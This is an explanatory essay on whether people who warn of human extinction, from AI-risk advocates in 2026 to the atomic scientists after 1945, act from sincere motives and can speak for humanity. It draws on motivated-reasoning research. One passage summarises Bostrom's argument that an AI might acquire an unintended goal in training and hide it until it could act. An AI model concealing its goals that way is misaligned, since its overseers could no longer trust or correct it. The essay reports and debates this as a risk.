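# The motives of people who warn of human extinction, and whether they can speak for humanity

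## Who the advocates are and what they are accused of

People who campaign to prevent human extinction are repeatedly asked what they really want and who asked them to speak for humanity. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb faced versions of both questions after 1945, and researchers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies face them now. The first question concerns motives, since critics suspect that the warnings serve some smaller purpose, such as profit or power. The second concerns standing, since extinction would affect everyone, yet most of the people who warn of it hold no office and have no electorate.

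Both questions drew more attention in the autumn of 2026. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) recounts in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8 and posted his reasons online. Coxon wrote that the builders of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within a few years. He anticipated the question of motives, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Within weeks, several commentators had replied that it worked like one anyway.

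### Existential risk and its advocates

In its narrow sense, "existential risk" means the risk that human beings die out. The wide sense, which the philosopher Toby Ord and many others in the field prefer, also includes outcomes that people survive but that permanently destroy most of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Everyone can recognise extinction, but someone has to define "potential", and since 2021 critics have argued over who gets to do it.

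In this report, an advocate is any person or organisation that campaigns publicly to reduce existential risk. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 attack on the idea of existential risk by the science writer Philip Ball, names several of the best-known advocates concerned with AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the technology, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also issues warnings.

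Much of the advocates' funding comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. An advocate need not be a longtermist, since someone who cares only about people alive today has reason enough to oppose something that would kill them all.

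### Five accusations

Critics most often accuse AI companies of warning about extinction to make money. Richard Seymour made this charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. The reasoning is that if a machine could kill everyone, it must be powerful enough to deserve an enormous share of society's investment.

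Attention can make the speaker famous, but the critics of 2026 worry more that it takes news coverage away from other subjects. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich.

Advocates accused of seeking control are usually accused of regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also blamed the company for a "regulatory frenzy" in the American states that he said was hurting start-ups.

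Other critics point to ideology. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, finds effective altruists, longtermists and "rationalists" (a loose, largely online community devoted to clearer thinking) everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it. Duncan is harsher, arguing that the rationalists fostered "salvation stories", abusive experiments and race science, and that the public should know this history before trusting people who came out of the community on AI.

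Finally, advocates are accused of acting from psychological need, either guilt or the wish to be a saviour. Alberto Romero turned to this explanation in 2023 because the simpler charges didn't seem to him to fit. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters*, he asked why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, held no equity in the company if he only wanted to get richer, and why academics with no business to protect were signing the same statements. He concluded that the most committed signatories want "an honor that only religion can provide", and that their doctrine grows out of self-importance and a sense of responsibility, with some self-blame. He added that many signatories don't fit this description.

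### Deceit, bias and effect

Each of these accusations comes in three versions, and people who argue about motives often switch between them. The first is conscious deceit: the advocate doesn't believe the warning, or exaggerates it on purpose. Sacks's word "strategy" suggests this version. The second is unconscious bias, or motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true, usually without noticing. Ball comes close to this when he writes that the technology companies cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions nobody else can understand, and "now seem to believe this myth themselves". The third concerns the effect of the warning, whatever the advocate believes or intends. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the doom talk of Coxon, Amodei and others helps to sell AI, "intentional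 or not", though he allows that the risks may be real.

Each version of the accusation needs different evidence. To show deceit, a critic has to show that what advocates say differs from what they believe, which private letters or emails might reveal. To show bias, a critic has to show that beliefs tend to follow interests across many people. A claim about effects depends on what happens to sales, investment or laws, regardless of what the advocates privately believe.

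In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls three popular stories about the motives behind AI warnings (hype, distraction and regulatory capture) "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this sort would be very stupid. As evidence about the outside experts, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human power. This is the wide sense of existential risk, so the figure is not a forecast of extinction alone.

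Alexander's replies seriously weaken the charge of deceit. They weaken the charge of bias less, since an academic's work also looks more important if the field might decide the fate of humanity. They don't answer Serazio at all, because a warning can be sincere and older than the company and still help it raise money. Seymour, for that matter, wrote in Jacobin that he didn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger.

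The claim about effects has a weakness too, because its defenders rarely measure any effects. Serazio reasons from what investors must want, arguing that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. That is plausible for investors but less obviously true of customers, and Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. The themes he found in more than seventy television commercials for AI included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which have little to do with extinction.

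### Sincerity, truth and authority

Suppose a man who sells fire alarms tells the tenants of a block of flats that there is smoke in the cellar. He stands to earn a commission if they believe him. He may be sincere, or he may say this at every door. Somebody has to go down and check for smoke, because the tenants can't tell from his commission whether there is any. He could be lying and happen to be right, or he could honestly mistake the smell of a boiler for smoke. Even if he is honest and there is smoke, he has no authority to sign the tenants up for his most expensive system or to decide which walls the fire brigade should knock through.

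Actual disputes divide in the same way. Seymour accepts that the insiders are sincere but rejects their theory. On authority, Amodei has made the critics' point himself. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in a television interview who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He had just said that he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions and wanted more regulation. His admission doesn't weaken the warning, because people can warn of a danger without a mandate. Advocates do need a mandate, or a substitute for one, to say what humanity wants or to choose on its behalf, and theories of representation differ over what could serve as a substitute.

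The accuracy of a forecast does not depend on how the people arguing about it behave, but the two questions are harder to keep apart in a quarrel than in theory. In October 2026 Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called the psychologist's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and accused him of personal attacks. Pinker had already denied this, saying that his main contribution was a set of arguments for why AI might not be so dangerous. In November Pinker (2026) returned to the forecast itself in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, including Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of extinguishing humanity.

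### When motives count as evidence

Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. A standard example is dismissing an alarm seller's warning about a danger in the cellar by saying, "You only say that because you sell alarms." The remark may be accurate about the seller's motive, but the tenants still don't know whether the cellar is dangerous.

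The salesman's motive does affect how far to rely on his word, which matters if the cellar is locked. In an invented example, the chance of smoke on any given day is 1 per cent. A neighbour with nothing to sell reports smoke nine times in ten when it is there and one time in a hundred when it isn't, so her report raises the chance to about 48 per cent. The salesman also reports smoke nine times in ten when it is there, but he reports it half the time when it isn't, so his report raises the chance to only about 1.8 per cent. His motive makes his report nearly worthless as evidence, but the report still doesn't lower the chance below 1 per cent, so a critic is wrong to treat a tainted warning as proof of safety.

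So how much weight motives deserve depends on how much the audience can check. Anyone can inspect some of the arguments for AI danger. In Jacobin, Seymour examines Bostrom's argument that a machine might pick up an unintended goal in training and would then have reason to hide it until it could act. Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Whether his objection is sound doesn't depend on what he or Bostrom stands to gain. But Hubinger's 10 per cent figure rests on experience inside a company that outsiders can't examine, so they have to take it largely on trust. Ball therefore has a fair complaint when he says that journalists asked too little about where such claims came from.

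Praise from people with a financial interest should also be discounted. When the investor Reid Hoffman responded to Sacks by calling Anthropic "one of the good guys", he disclosed that his firm had invested in the company (Fortune, 2025).

### Mencken and Schmitt

Two old lines often appear in arguments of this kind. One is by the American journalist H. L. Mencken, who called the urge to save humanity "almost always only a false-face for the urge to rule it." The quotation is genuine. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2015) places it on page 247 of the 1997 edition of *Minority Report*, followed by the sentence "Power is what all messiahs really seek: not the chance to serve." The book is a collection of notes that Mencken had jotted down for later use. According to History News Network's *H. L. Mencken* (2004), he had finished the notes by 1948 and edited them himself. Time's *The Last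 of Mencken* called the book "a last lusty Bronx cheer" in 1956, the year he died. Altered versions of the quotation also circulate, such as Econlib's (2013), which has "false front" for "false-face" and stops at "the urge to rule".

Mencken's line is weak evidence. "Almost always" is a claim about frequency, but he offers no cases, only a second assertion about messiahs. Someone would still have to test his suspicion on particular people.

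The other line comes from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt. "Whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", he wrote in *The Concept of the Political* (1932), slightly modifying, by his own account, an expression of the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's. Out of context it sounds like Mencken, but the reason Schmitt gives in the next sentence has more to do with standing than with motive. Seizing and monopolising the word "humanity", he writes, can mean "denying the enemy the quality of being human", and a war against such an enemy can become extremely inhuman. Alan Jacobs, in his blog post *humanism renewed*, argues that readers who quote only the first sentence misunderstand Schmitt, who objects to the powerful capturing the idea of humanity and doesn't want to abolish it.

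Schmitt is an uncomfortable authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records his intellectual support for National Socialism and his active involvement in it. Rejecting his argument for that reason would be the genetic fallacy again, because readers can assess the argument without trusting him.

Schmitt's criticism applies less clearly to advocates of extinction prevention. He had in mind a state that claims to fight for humanity against another state, and he held that humanity as such has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". An engineered plague would kill people in every country, so someone who warns of it in humanity's name does not deny the word to anyone. But a remedy such as a treaty, a ban, a world authority or a head start for one careful company would favour some people over others, and those who object to it may then be described as enemies of human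 survival.

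## How a claim about someone's motives can be tested

Mencken gave no cases to support his suspicion of people who want to save humanity, and nobody has run an experiment on such people. But psychologists have spent decades testing whether ordinary people believe what they would like to believe. Their results are mainly relevant to the charge of unconscious bias, not to the charge of deceit or to whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

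### Wanting and believing

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed earlier experiments and distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), and wanting a particular answer (a directional goal). A directional goal affects which memories and rules of thumb people use. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits her to study. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have made her remember other things. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers.

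Kunda also argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that they think would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. A man who longs to be important therefore needs reasons to convince himself that the world is about to end, and other people can examine those reasons whatever his motives.

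Kunda's review includes experiments on reducing bias. In one, Philip Tetlock told some participants in a simulated murder trial that they would have to justify their verdicts to others. These participants relied less than the others on the evidence they saw first, but only if Tetlock told them before they saw any evidence. If the same holds outside the laboratory, making an advocate defend a view he formed years ago won't remove whatever bias went into it.

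Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s raised a damaging objection to the whole line of research. They pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. For example, a student who has passed every previous exam and then fails one has good reason to suspect that the exam was at fault.

### Prior beliefs that look like motives

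Thirty years later, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) made a related objection to two common experimental designs. In one, which the paper calls Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but tell some readers that the study reached a conclusion their party likes and others that it reached the opposite. In the other, Party Cues, everyone gets the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. When readers prefer the version that suits their party, researchers often infer that politics has distorted their reasoning. Tappin and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, because the switch changes other things besides motivation. The notes to an interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, suggest one likely alternative explanation, "plain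 old boring prior beliefs".

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Anna is 90 per cent sure that a gun law reduces murders, and Ben thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it does. Both think a new study is equally likely to be sound and give the right answer, or to be worthless and give an answer no better than a coin toss. The study reports that the law reduces murders. By the rules of probability, Anna should now put the chance that the study is sound at about 64 per cent, and Ben at about 17 per cent. An experimenter who saw only their ratings might accuse both of bias, even though neither prefers either answer.

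*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoided the problem by fitting each message to what the participant already believed. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008 (54 per million Americans) and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave a number she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then chose at random between "True News", which was always right, and "Fake News", which was always wrong. Without naming the source, it told the participant that the answer was higher than her guess, or that it was lower. She then rated the chance that the message came from True News, and a more accurate rating gave her a better chance of a $10 bonus.

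Someone who had guessed 50 had in effect just said that "greater than 50" and "less than 50" were equally likely. Neither message could therefore tell her anything about its source. In Thaler's model, slightly simplified, her belief after the message is

log-odds of True News afterwards = log-odds before + log(½ ÷ ½) + φ × (how much more she would like the message to be true than false)

The middle term, the evidence in the message, is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The symbol φ stands for her susceptibility to motivated reasoning, which is also zero in a perfect reasoner. So if Republicans tend to trust the message "greater than" on this question and Democrats tend to trust "less than", their different starting beliefs can't explain the difference.

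Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 Americans who passed his attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two main parties. On nine political topics, they rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones, because a false message always pointed further in the direction in which they were already wrong. A replication a year later, with the hypotheses registered in advance, confirmed the results.

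Some participants may not have understood what a median is, but the gap was about as wide when Thaler looked at guesses exactly halfway between a participant's own upper and lower bounds. A second look at any question might also bring people closer to their party's view, and this is harder to rule out. Thaler has only indirect evidence against it, such as the nearly equal time participants spent on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) and unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds).

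Nine points is a moderate effect, and because it is an average over thousands of ratings, it can't show that any particular person is biased. Researchers also can't run this experiment on extinction, because it needs a question with a known numerical answer. But the result does make a general suspicion of bias reasonable. Educated people can't assume they are exempt, since education, like age, income and religion, made little difference to the size of the effect.

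### Judging the other side

People who accuse others of bad motives are often judging people they dislike. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate the motives of either their own party or the other one. Participants rating their own party rated love of its own side at 4.47 on average and hatred of its opponents at 3.63. For the other party, the ratings were nearly reversed, at 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hatred.

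The same pattern appeared when 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians explained support for violence on each side, although the Palestinians rated love and hatred almost equally as motives of their own side (3.34 and 3.29). Among another 498 Israelis, those who saw more hatred and less love behind Palestinian violence were somewhat less willing to negotiate (correlation of −0.23).

The most hopeful result came from 331 Americans, some of whom the researchers offered money for judging the other party accurately. Participants without the offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those with the offer gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70. Apparently people can explain the other side's behavior more generously when they have a reason to, though some may have guessed which answer would pay.

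Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, without claiming that the answers are wrong. Hostile explanations of a group's motives are sometimes right. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, football fans and supporters of political parties played games in which they could keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it in a way that hurt the other group. Hatred was also a motive, depending partly on how bitter the rivalry was. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, people who felt more threatened by the other side rated its motives as worse, but rated their own side's motives much as other people did. Advocates who fear extinction and critics who fear the power of AI companies should probably both allow for this.

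An accusation about motives can also be very effective. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 American adults a series of scientific claims, either invented or too obscure for participants to have firm opinions about. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims were presented alone, and others with a damaging fact about the study or the scientist. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the table gives the average change from the rating of the claim alone.

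| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
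| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The top four items did not differ reliably from one another, so learning that a company paid the scientist did about as much damage as learning that he had made up his data. The bottom two items had no reliable effect.

That seems out of proportion, although people who can't check a claim have some reason to discount an interested party. Barnes and colleagues don't say how people should respond, but they mention that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. Audiences with firm opinions about AI may react less strongly than people reading about foot powder. Still, a critic who can point to a payment may see little need to find the flaw in the argument.

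### Five tests

The experiments describe groups, so someone who accuses a specific person has to rely on cruder evidence. Five tests are useful in disputes over extinction warnings.

The timing test is to check whether a person held a belief before having anything to gain from it. If an executive gave the same warning ten years before founding a company, the company's profits can't have produced the belief. Alexander uses this test when he argues that the heads of AI companies were worried before they had companies. Gains other than money also count, since a young writer who owns no shares may win friends and readers with a frightening idea. An early date doesn't show that the person still believes the warning, and a late belief isn't always suspect. A nurse who starts campaigning for smoke alarms after taking a job on a burns ward probably changed her mind because of what she saw there.

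What a person gave up is often better evidence, because people seldom make sacrifices for views they don't hold. The usual example is a resignation. A sacrifice shows that someone believes a claim, but not that the claim is true, and people have given up careers and even their lives for prophecies that failed. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Someone who leaves a company may keep valuable shares, have other offers, or become far better known than any employee, so the critic has to estimate what the person lost on balance. The lack of a sacrifice proves little, since many sincere people never have to make one.

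In the comparison test, a critic checks whether people with different or opposite interests hold the same belief. The most useful witness is someone whose interests favor the opposite belief, such as a brewery's doctor who reports that beer damages the liver. Agreement is weaker evidence if everyone got the idea from the same book, or if people with different employers want the approval of the same friends. When groups disagree, the test doesn't show which of them is biased. If AI company employees were more alarmed than academics, they might be exaggerating, or they might have seen something the academics hadn't.

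The private-record test compares what a person says in public with their letters, emails and memos. Of the available tests, it comes closest to detecting lies, but it is much weaker against bias, because people who have fooled themselves write the same thing in private. People may also exaggerate in private. A founder who wants to recruit a partner may exaggerate to him as freely as to a journalist. Whoever releases the documents may also have chosen the worst ones. Barnes and colleagues recall the emails of climate scientists that leaked in 2009, which contained personal attacks on other researchers and probably made people trust the scientists somewhat less. But those attacks don't show that the scientists privately doubted that the climate is warming.

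Finally, the symmetry test means applying the same suspicion to the accuser as to the accused. The legal scholar Dan Kahan noted in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes reason towards the conclusions they want. He called this humbling, unless people notice it only in those who disagree with them. Effective altruists, for example, often complain that critics misread their motives. In *Criticism is sanctified in EA*, a discussion on their forum, one contributor wrote that critics sometimes "hate the project for reasons that aren't what's explicitly stated". That may be true, but it is also a claim about motives and needs the same kind of evidence as the critics' claims.

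The symmetry test can expose a double standard, but it can't clear anyone of an accusation. A man accused of greed doesn't disprove the charge by showing that his accuser is greedy too. The test also misleads anyone who assumes that all interests are equally large. A climatologist on a fixed salary and an oil company both have something at stake in the climate debate, but the oil company has far more.

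### What a resignation is worth

Suppose that a researcher warns that her company's product could kill everyone, and that a listener thinks she is as likely to be sincere as not. She then resigns in order to repeat the warning. All the figures here are invented. If a sincere person is ten times likelier to do this than an insincere one, the listener should multiply the odds of sincerity by ten:

1:1 × 10 = 10:1, or about 91 per cent

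That is a large change, but so far it concerns only the researcher. To learn anything about the danger, the listener also needs to know how much likelier sincere alarm is when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose it is twice as likely, because insiders see useful things but also frighten one another. The listener started with a 20 per cent belief in the danger, which is odds of 1 to 4. Even if he becomes completely certain that she is sincere, he gets only to

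1:4 × 2 = 2:4, or about 33 per cent

If he were certain that she was insincere, her warning would tell him nothing and his estimate would stay at 20 per cent. On these figures, his view of her motives can change his estimate by 13 points at most. When he is 91 per cent confident that she is sincere, his estimate is already about 32 per cent, so becoming certain would add only one more point.

He would do better to ask how good her judgement is. If sincere alarm were ten times more likely when the danger was real than when it wasn't, being certain that she meant it would raise his estimate that the danger is real from 20 to 71 per cent. That ratio depends on what she could observe at the company, and on whether someone like her would have become alarmed even if there were no danger. Defenders who offer a resignation as proof of danger haven't assessed the judgement of the person who resigned.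 Critics who dismiss the 13 points as trivial are also mistaken, because a rise from 20 to 33 per cent in the chance of everyone dying would be an excellent reason to look further.

### Who joins and who stays away

One reason to set that ratio low is that alarmed people are more likely to choose the work. In another invented case, 1,000 students read an argument that AI could cause extinction, and 50 find it convincing. Forty of those 50 take jobs in AI safety, as do 10 of the other 950. Four-fifths of the field now believes the argument, although 95 per cent of the readers were unconvinced, and nobody has lied or reasoned badly. A newspaper could truthfully report that most specialists are worried, but the figure would mainly reflect who took the jobs. A count of how many specialists changed their minds in each direction after joining the field would be more informative.

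Doubters who do join may keep quiet. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described a small, interconnected group of funders and concluded that people have little to gain and possibly much to lose by objecting to longtermist projects. The participant knew many people who found longtermism implausible and had decided it wasn't smart to say so. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the field is less united than it looks from outside.

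Selection also affects the critics. The blogger titotal, who is sceptical of AI extinction risk, admits in *Motivation gaps* (2024) that much of the criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy. On titotal's explanation, people who think AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to organise, write careful arguments and prepare replies to objections, while people who disagree usually read an article or two and move on. Few of the people who disagree will spend dozens of hours on a debate they consider mistaken. titotal compares them to atheists, hardly any of whom care enough to go door to door. The critics who remain therefore tend to be angry about something.

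In *Motivation gaps* (2024), titotal put funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars and could find almost no organisation devoted to scepticism about extinction. titotal argues that a newcomer who finds polished warnings and sloppy rebuttals therefore learns very little about who is right. The better-motivated side is sometimes correct, as were the people who worried most about ozone-destroying gases, an example titotal also gives.

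Money and politics can give a warning's critics as much reason to argue as its supporters have. According to titotal, fossil fuel companies gave people ample reason to produce polished arguments against climate science, even though those arguments were false. A reader replied to the post that some people already have immense financial reasons to keep worries about AI extinction from becoming politically powerful. That objection has grown stronger as governments have moved towards regulating AI, though a company that wants to stop a law can lobby against it without studying the argument that AI could cause extinction.

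Selection probably works in both directions among the people who build AI. Those who expect the technology to kill everyone have a strong reason not to work on it, which would leave the less worried behind, but expecting it to become powerful soon is a strong reason to start a company and makes it easier to find investors. Academics who remember earlier bursts of hype may prefer to sound sober. The survey by Grace and colleagues is useful because most of its respondents had presumably not entered the field to prevent extinction. It therefore avoids the worst of the recruitment problem, although worried researchers may still have been more willing to answer.

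Anyone can construct a plausible incentive for either side, so doing so settles little. In 2019 some sceptics argued that researchers and companies had a financial reason to predict that powerful AI would come soon. They did have that incentive, but AI still advanced very fast afterwards.

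## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1963

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were probably the first large group to campaign against a man-made danger to all of humanity. Historians have since read many of their private letters and some Soviet and American government files, so their motives are easier to test than those of most campaigners today.

### From Chicago to Washington

The campaign began in secret in June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, when seven scientists sent a report to the US Secretary of War. They worked in the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The report is now called *The Franck Report* (1945), after their chairman, the physicist James Franck.

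Franck and colleagues warned that America could keep its lead for only a few years, because physicists elsewhere already understood the basic science. They argued that bombing Japan without warning would start an arms race and make other countries distrust American promises. They thought it would be better to set off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and then negotiate. They also sketched two systems of control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make a bomb, though this would rule out nuclear power too. Alternatively, countries could mine freely while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium.

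The *Franck Report* says that the scientists who wrote it do "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy", and that they are speaking up because they know of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". This is the position of a witness, but the report gives a good deal of advice, including the suggestion that America might have to scatter the population of its cities. The scientists also had a professional interest, since they wanted any controls to leave as much freedom for peaceful research as safety allowed.

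After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists. Their first public fight was over the May-Johnson bill, drafted in the War Department and introduced that October. It would have let serving military officers help run atomic energy and imposed long prison sentences on scientists who breached secrecy. Young physicists went to Washington to lobby against it, and in 1946 Congress passed a rival bill that set up a civilian commission. The lobbyists had an obvious interest in defeating the May-Johnson bill, because it would have restricted what they could say. But interest alone doesn't explain which side scientists took, since Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, faced the same restrictions and at first supported the bill.

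In March 1946 the movement published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback edited by Dexter Masters and the physicist Katharine Way. In it, Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York. Einstein, Oppenheimer, the journalist Walter Lippmann and General Henry Arnold, the head of the army air forces, also contributed. The title presented only two futures, and the investor Peter Thiel later used the same choice in a warning about world government.

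The scientists placed most of their practical hopes in an international agency. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that debates among American scientists contributed to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to develop atomic energy. America would give up its bombs once controls were in place. Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused it and demanded a ban on the weapons first.

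### Guilt, naivety, authority and communism

President Truman thought Oppenheimer's problem was guilt. In a 1946 letter he complained of a "cry-baby scientist" who had come to his office wringing his hands and saying they had blood on them. Oppenheimer gave people reason to see him this way when he told an audience in 1947 that physicists had "known sin". The mathematician John von Neumann, according to his friend Stanislaw Ulam, said of such remarks that people sometimes confess to a sin to take credit for it.

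Guilt was common. Sylvia Nickerson's *Taking a Stand* (2013) quotes a letter in which Max Born, who had never worked on nuclear weapons, said he felt responsible "for what physics has collectively done". Nickerson concludes that scientists joined the peace movement partly to relieve their consciences. But remorse over Hiroshima can't explain the Franck Report, which its authors finished eight weeks before the bombing. They may have wanted to publish it afterwards to show that they had seen the problems coming, as an army officer who handled the request in 1946 believed.

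The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made the best case that supporters of world government were naive. In "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1949), he argued that governments can't create a community by decree and that fear of destruction wouldn't create one either. He was criticising the supporters' judgement, and someone could accept his argument and still think their motives were entirely good.

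Other people feared that scientists wanted power. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Some of the philosopher Bertrand Russell's writing supports this suspicion. By Nickerson's account, he thought scientists' opinions on nuclear weapons should outweigh those of national and military leaders, because scientists had learned to be detached. But he also told the geneticist Hermann Muller that scientists had "no special competence" in how to avoid war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was also confident that he was serving humanity. According to CERN Courier, when the physicist Arthur Compton asked whether he put America above mankind, Groves said that mankind came first but challenged Compton to name an agency that could serve it better than the United States.

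The most dangerous accusation was communism. In 1947 the congressman J. Parnell Thomas published a magazine article called "Reds in Our Atom-Bomb Plants". That same year, four leading Soviet scientists attacked Einstein's support for world government as a cover for American capitalists who wanted to dominate the world, while the FBI was collecting material on him as a suspected communist sympathiser. These two suspicions could hardly both be true. One of the four Soviet scientists, Nikolai Semenov, later attended the East-West meetings that grew out of a manifesto Einstein had signed.

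### A manifesto for the species

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and fallout covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That December Russell, then in his eighties, gave a radio talk about the danger. Born wrote to suggest a statement by Nobel prizewinners, and Russell drafted one. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* explains that he sent it first to Einstein, whose name would make other scientists more willing to sign. Einstein signed it a few days before he died.

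Russell released the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) in London on July 9. The signatories said they were speaking "as human beings, members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", and that the experts "who know most are the most gloomy". They asked governments to settle all their disputes peacefully.

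Anyone can speak as a human being, so speaking that way gave the signatories no special authority. Russell tried to earn it by choosing eminent people who disagreed about politics, so that nobody could put their agreement down to ideology. He reportedly told the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie that he was anxious to work with him precisely because Joliot-Curie was a communist. Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel prizes, and Russell was the only one who wasn't a scientist. He had told Einstein that bringing in people from other fields would make it harder to avoid politics.

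The eleven signatories were much less varied than humanity. Ten lived in Europe or North America, and the other was Hideki Yukawa of Japan. Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only one from a communist country. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (Andrew Bone, 2001) reports that Russell had also approached a Soviet physicist, an Indian physicist and a Chinese geologist, and regretted failing to get them. No women signed, nor did anyone from Africa or Latin America. Irène Joliot-Curie, who had shared a Nobel prize with her husband and campaigned for peace, is conspicuously absent.

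Some of the people who refused to sign the declaration had thought hard about whether its signatories had the standing to make it. Alexander Haddow, a cancer researcher, said he would feel "a little presumptuous" unless the British signatories were more representative of British science. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist, didn't want to take a position before finishing his research on fallout. Niels Bohr asked what new information the declaration could contain. Wolfgang Pauli doubted that scientists alone had enough moral force to move governments. Harold Urey and the Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn objected to the communists involved, and Siegbahn warned that the Soviet side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda.

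Russell's letters also reveal a compromise that the public couldn't see. The manifesto promises "no single word which should appeal to one group rather than to another", but one paragraph welcomes an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, then a favourite Soviet demand and a policy Russell opposed. He admitted to Muller that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". Bone also found an unpublished typescript from that December in which Russell credits the nuclear weapons on both sides with preserving the peace. These documents show that he bargained over a text he presented as standing above politics, but not that he lied about the danger.

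### Russell and the threat of war

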